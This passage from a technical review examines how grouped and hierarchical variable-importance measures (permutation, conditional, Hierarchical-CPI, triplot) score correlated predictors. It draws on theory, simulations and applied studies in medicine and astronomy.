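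Published studies that apply either version appear to be rare. One index of software mentions links a single paper to Pękala and colleagues' package, but the link is a mistake. *Visualization and Interpretation of Multivariate Associations with Disease Risk Markers* (2019), by Schillemans, Shi, Liu and colleagues, presents a different tool with the same name, made for metabolomics, the study of small molecules in the body. It condenses many measurements into a few components, then plots those components with their links to diet or other exposures and to disease risk. It does not score the predictors of an arbitrary model.

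The Python module is harder to assess, because figures for dalex as a whole don't reveal how many users call the aspect functions.

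## What theory and controlled tests say about scoring groups

An additive model sums separate contributions from different predictors. For such models, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, proved an exact formula for the permutation importance of a group G under squared error:

importance of G = 2 × variance of G's contribution to the prediction

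The proof assumes that the model is the true rule, so its errors are pure noise. It allows predictors in G to interact with each other, but not with predictors outside G. Shuffling G therefore changes only G's contribution to the prediction, replacing each row's contribution with another row's. The added error is the difference between two independent draws of the same quantity, so its variance is twice that of a single draw.

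For a linear model with coefficients β, the formula expands to

importance of G = Σ 2βⱼ²·Var(xⱼ) + Σ 4βⱼβₖ·Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

The sum on the left adds the single scores of the members of G. The sum on the right covers each pair of members and is the amount that correlation adds or removes. In model A, the sum on the right is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 and each member scores 2 on its own, so the pair scores 2 + 2 + 3.8 = 7.8.

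### When two predictors pull in opposite directions

A group can also score less than its members, because the correlation term in the formula can be negative. For the rule y = X1 − X2 + ε, at the same correlation of 0.95, the single scores add up to 4 and the correlation term is −3.8, so the pair scores 0.2.

The joint score is the better guide here. The difference X1 − X2 has a variance of 0.1, so knowing both predictors can reduce the mean squared error by at most 0.1. The joint score is twice that maximum, as the formula requires, while each single score is twenty times that maximum. The single scores mostly measure what the model predicts for rows that would almost never occur.

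The pair can be useful despite a low joint score. If the noise variance is 0.01, the pair explains 91 percent of the variance in the outcome, and the model's error without any shuffling is only 0.1. Yet a global triplot with default settings would show a bar of 1.42 for each predictor and a joint score of 0.46, so a reader could easily conclude that the group matters less than its members.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, found the same pattern with a measure that involves no shuffling. A generalized additive model learns a separate curve for each predictor and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of predictors. The measure scores a group by adding its members' contributions in each row, taking the absolute value of the sum, and averaging over all rows.

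One test of the measure used a million simulated rows in which the outcome was 1 if x exceeded z and 0 otherwise. As the correlation between x and z increased, the importance of the group containing both fell, approaching zero as the correlation approached one. In another test, the outcome depended only on x and noise, and the group's importance was the same however strongly z was correlated with x. When z was an exact copy of x, the model split the importance equally between them.

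Under this measure, a group can never score more than the sum of its members' scores. In model A, each predictor would score 0.80 and the pair 1.58, just under the sum of 1.60. Under permutation with squared error, the pair scores nearly twice the sum of its members' permutation scores. A group score above that sum may therefore reflect the choice of measure, so it is weak evidence of a special joint effect.

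### Tests with random forests

The formula describes a model that has learned the true rule, but a random forest only approximates that rule. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore trained forests on simulated datasets of 1,000 rows, with groups of up to 16 predictors, and repeated each experiment 500 times. When the predictors in a group had correlations of 0.9 and all contributed to the outcome, the joint score rose as the group grew. The sum of the single scores fell, so using it to measure importance would have made larger groups look less important.

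They also tested groups in which only one member mattered. The single scores of the irrelevant members were too high, so the sum of the single scores overstated the group's importance, while the joint score hardly changed between 2 and 16 members. This is some of the most direct evidence that group scores can be more accurate than single scores. However, the covariances printed for this experiment are impossible. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.9 and one of them has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, the other must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with the outcome, but the paper lists it as zero. The simulation probably gave the irrelevant predictors a coefficient of zero instead, which would fit the reported results.

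Larger groups often score higher because they contain more information. Gregorutti and colleagues divide each group's score by its number of members when they compare groups of different sizes, a choice they call heuristic. Triplot does not make this adjustment, so a high score near the root of its tree may be weak evidence that the predictors that joined last are important.

### Correlation between groups

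Joint permutation breaks a group's relations with predictors outside it, and the formula above has no term for those relations. A group therefore gets the same score whether or not the other predictors duplicate its information.

Bosschieter and colleagues studied depressive symptoms using 154 measurements from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents. They sorted the measurements into nine groups, such as sleep, personality and brain networks. Five of the groups scored higher than the best single measurement, emotional stability. The top group, life events and trauma, contained many correlated items that had low individual scores. All nine groups had substantial scores, but a model trained on only the top three was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine. The other six groups influenced the full model's predictions but added little information that the top three lacked.

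The choice of method also affected the ranking. Bosschieter and colleagues' measure ranked neuropsychological tests third, while two permutation-based methods ranked them fifth and seventh. The top two groups were the same under all three methods.

Correlation between groups also means that shuffling one group still makes the model extrapolate. Suppose a predictor in one group has a correlation of 0.7 with a predictor in another, which is possible when a triplot tree is cut at 0.6. If both are normally distributed, their standardized values differ by more than 2 in about 1 percent of real rows, but in 16 percent of rows after one group is shuffled.

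### Conditional importance

Conditional importance deals with both problems by changing a predictor or group only in ways that fit the rest of the row. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues developed a version for forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). Their method finds the other predictors whose correlation with the predictor being scored is at least 0.2. It then divides the data into cells at the points where each tree splits those other predictors, and shuffles the predictor being scored only within each cell.

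Strobl and colleagues tested this on twelve simulated predictors, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Ordinary permutation greatly overstated the importance of these four, including one that had no effect on the outcome. Conditional permutation gave scores much closer to the true pattern, although it still favoured the correlated predictors somewhat. In real data on 310 protein fragments, switching to conditional permutation moved one chemical property from 11th to 7th place, above two properties that had ranked higher mainly because they were correlated with influential ones.

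Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases* describes the ordinary behaviour as "not outright wrong", because importance can be defined in different ways when predictors are correlated. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, use a threshold to adjust how close the score is to the ordinary measure.

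Single conditional scores are easiest to understand next to a group score. The table compares the two rules at a correlation of 0.95, using squared error.

| True rule | X1, ordinary | X1, conditional | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 | 2 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| X1 − X2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the sum, losing X1 worsens predictions only slightly because X2 carries nearly the same information, but losing both worsens them a lot. With the difference, losing either predictor worsens predictions about as much as losing both, because neither is useful without the other. The single scores are the same for both rules, so only comparing them with the pair's score distinguishes predictors that can replace each other from predictors that work only together.

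### Hierarchical-CPI

Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, combined conditional importance with a tree of groups. Their method, Hierarchical-CPI, extends the conditional scores for fixed groups that Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2024) had introduced. It works as follows:

1. Build a tree of predictors with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variation within groups.
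2. Divide the data into several parts, and train the predictive model on all but one of them.
3. For each group in the tree, train another model that predicts the group's values from all the other predictors. Use it to draw realistic replacement values for the rows left out of training.
4. Record how much the loss on those rows rises when the replacements take the place of the real values.
5. Repeat this with each part left out in turn, and use a t-test to check whether the average rise is above zero.
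6. Raise each group's p-value to the highest p-value among the larger groups that contain it.

A small group can therefore count as important only if every larger group that contains it does too. With a further correction for the number of predictors, the method is designed to keep the chance of any false finding below a chosen level, usually 5 percent. The proof assumes that the predictive model is close to optimal. The t-test also treats the results from different parts as independent, which they are not, because the models share training data. With ten parts, any two models have eight ninths of their training rows in common.

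Simulations are therefore an important check. Paillard and colleagues generated 400 rows of data with 124 predictors, grouped into correlated blocks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In a linear version, 5 or 10 predictors affected the outcome. In a nonlinear version, 5 predictors affected it through a logarithm, squares and a product. The predictive model for the nonlinear version was a small neural network. They ran each setting 100 times, varying the correlation and the amount of noise.

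Hierarchical-CPI controlled false findings even when the predictors were very highly correlated or the data were very noisy. It was as good as ordinary conditional permutation at separating relevant from irrelevant predictors, and its running time was of the same order, because a tree of p predictors contains only 2p − 1 groups, including the single predictors. SAGE, a method that averages a predictor's effect over many combinations of the others, took far longer.

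Paillard and colleagues then applied the method to brain scans from 1,616 people, using grey matter density in 116 regions. In a model that separated Alzheimer's disease from milder impairment, the left and right caudate nuclei were significant as a pair, but neither had a significant conditional score on its own. The two regions have a correlation of 0.84, so each adds little once the other is known.

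### Sharing a group's importance among its members

When correlations are extremely high, conditional scores can vanish for every predictor. Paillard and colleagues saw this in recordings of electrical brain activity from 1,234 people who opened and closed their eyes. The data had 442 readings, all correlated above 0.9 with each other, and no single reading was significant.

Their remedy passes importance down the tree so that the scores of the two branches below each join add up to the group's score. If both branches have clear importance of their own, each keeps its score and receives half of the remainder of the group's score. In model A, each predictor would receive 3.9 of the pair's 7.8, compared with a conditional score of 0.2.

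The paper is inconsistent about what happens when only one branch has clear importance. According to the text, the weak branch keeps its low score, to avoid false findings, but the printed formula gives it all the remaining importance. In model B, which uses only X1, the formula would leave X1 with just its small conditional score and give the unused X2 most of the pair's 7.8. The formula may contain a mistake, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to check it.

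With sharing, the method selected 55 of the 442 readings, and a model trained only on those kept 96 percent of the full model's performance. Most of the importance lay near 10 hertz at the back of the head, where closing the eyes is known to increase activity. This is encouraging, but with correlations this high, many other sets of 55 readings might predict almost as well. Paillard and colleagues have not proved that sharing controls false findings, although they observed far fewer with it than with SAGE.

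Unlike triplot, Hierarchical-CPI tests whether a group's score could be due to chance, and it avoids most unrealistic rows. Its main drawback is the extra modelling. With 37 predictors and ten parts, it has to train 720 models to generate replacement values, while triplot needs only predictions from an existing model. If those extra models are poor, the replacements will be unrealistic too. Hierarchical-CPI also doesn't provide scores for a single prediction, as triplot does.

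### Galaxies, quasars and stars

A recent astronomy study shows how much a group score can depend on the other predictors in the model. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained random forests to distinguish galaxies, quasars and stars. Three of their predictors described an object's apparent size, and any one of them determines the other two. They were the radius, its logarithm, and a compactness measure roughly equal to one divided by the radius.

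Shuffling the three size variables one at a time reduced the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by a total of 0.0007, while shuffling them together reduced it by 0.0021. Grouping tripled the apparent importance of size, but size was still the least important of five groups.

The larger change came from removing redshift, which measures how far an object's light has shifted toward longer wavelengths. Without it, the same group of size measurements scored 0.1422, about 68 times as much. Redshift separates stars from galaxies almost perfectly, so a model that includes it relies little on apparent size. Sadeghi and Karami caution that 0.1422 measures how much the model relies on size. Adding the two recalculated versions of the radius and surface brightness to the original measurements did not improve accuracy.

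The groups are based on physical meaning, and surface brightness has a group of its own. Surface brightness is calculated from an object's brightness and radius, so it still carries information about size after the size group is shuffled. The size group's score may therefore be too low, and some of the shuffled rows describe objects whose size and surface brightness don't match.

### Was triplot the first?

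Other methods used the correlation between variables to explore models before triplot did. Pękala and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, triplot is the first to use it directly, which is wrong if taken literally. Strobl and colleagues used correlations to decide which predictors to condition on twelve years before triplot's release. Gregorutti and colleagues compared importance scores before and after merging correlated flight measurements, in a study of why aircraft land too far down the runway. Pękala and colleagues cite that study and mention RFgroove, an R package from 2015 that scores groups of predictors in random forests. In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland adapted Shapley values to dependent predictors.

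Unlike those two forest methods, an earlier method that uses a tree of groups works with any type of model. Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, start with a hierarchy of predictors and measure how much the loss changes when they perturb each group. They built the hierarchy by clustering in a study of viral genes, and had 8,740 groups and single predictors to test in a study of asthma. Their procedure starts at the top and tests a group's members only if the group is significant, while limiting the expected share of false findings. It returns the smallest groups whose importance is statistically significant.

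This procedure assumes that a group containing an important predictor will also be important. That assumption can fail with the rule X1 − X2, where the pair scores far lower than either member, so the search might stop before it reaches them. Lee and colleagues' simulated data could not reveal this problem because all 500 predictors were independent and the groups were random.

Group scores for single predictions also had a precedent in LIME. To explain how a model classifies an image, LIME divides the image into patches of neighbouring pixels and scores each patch as a unit. Triplot's local method does something similar for tabular data, and its groups can be based on correlations between predictors.

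The combination does seem new, especially the plot, which shows single scores, group scores and the correlation tree side by side for almost any model. An analyst can see how a group's score changes as the group grows, without first choosing a cutoff.
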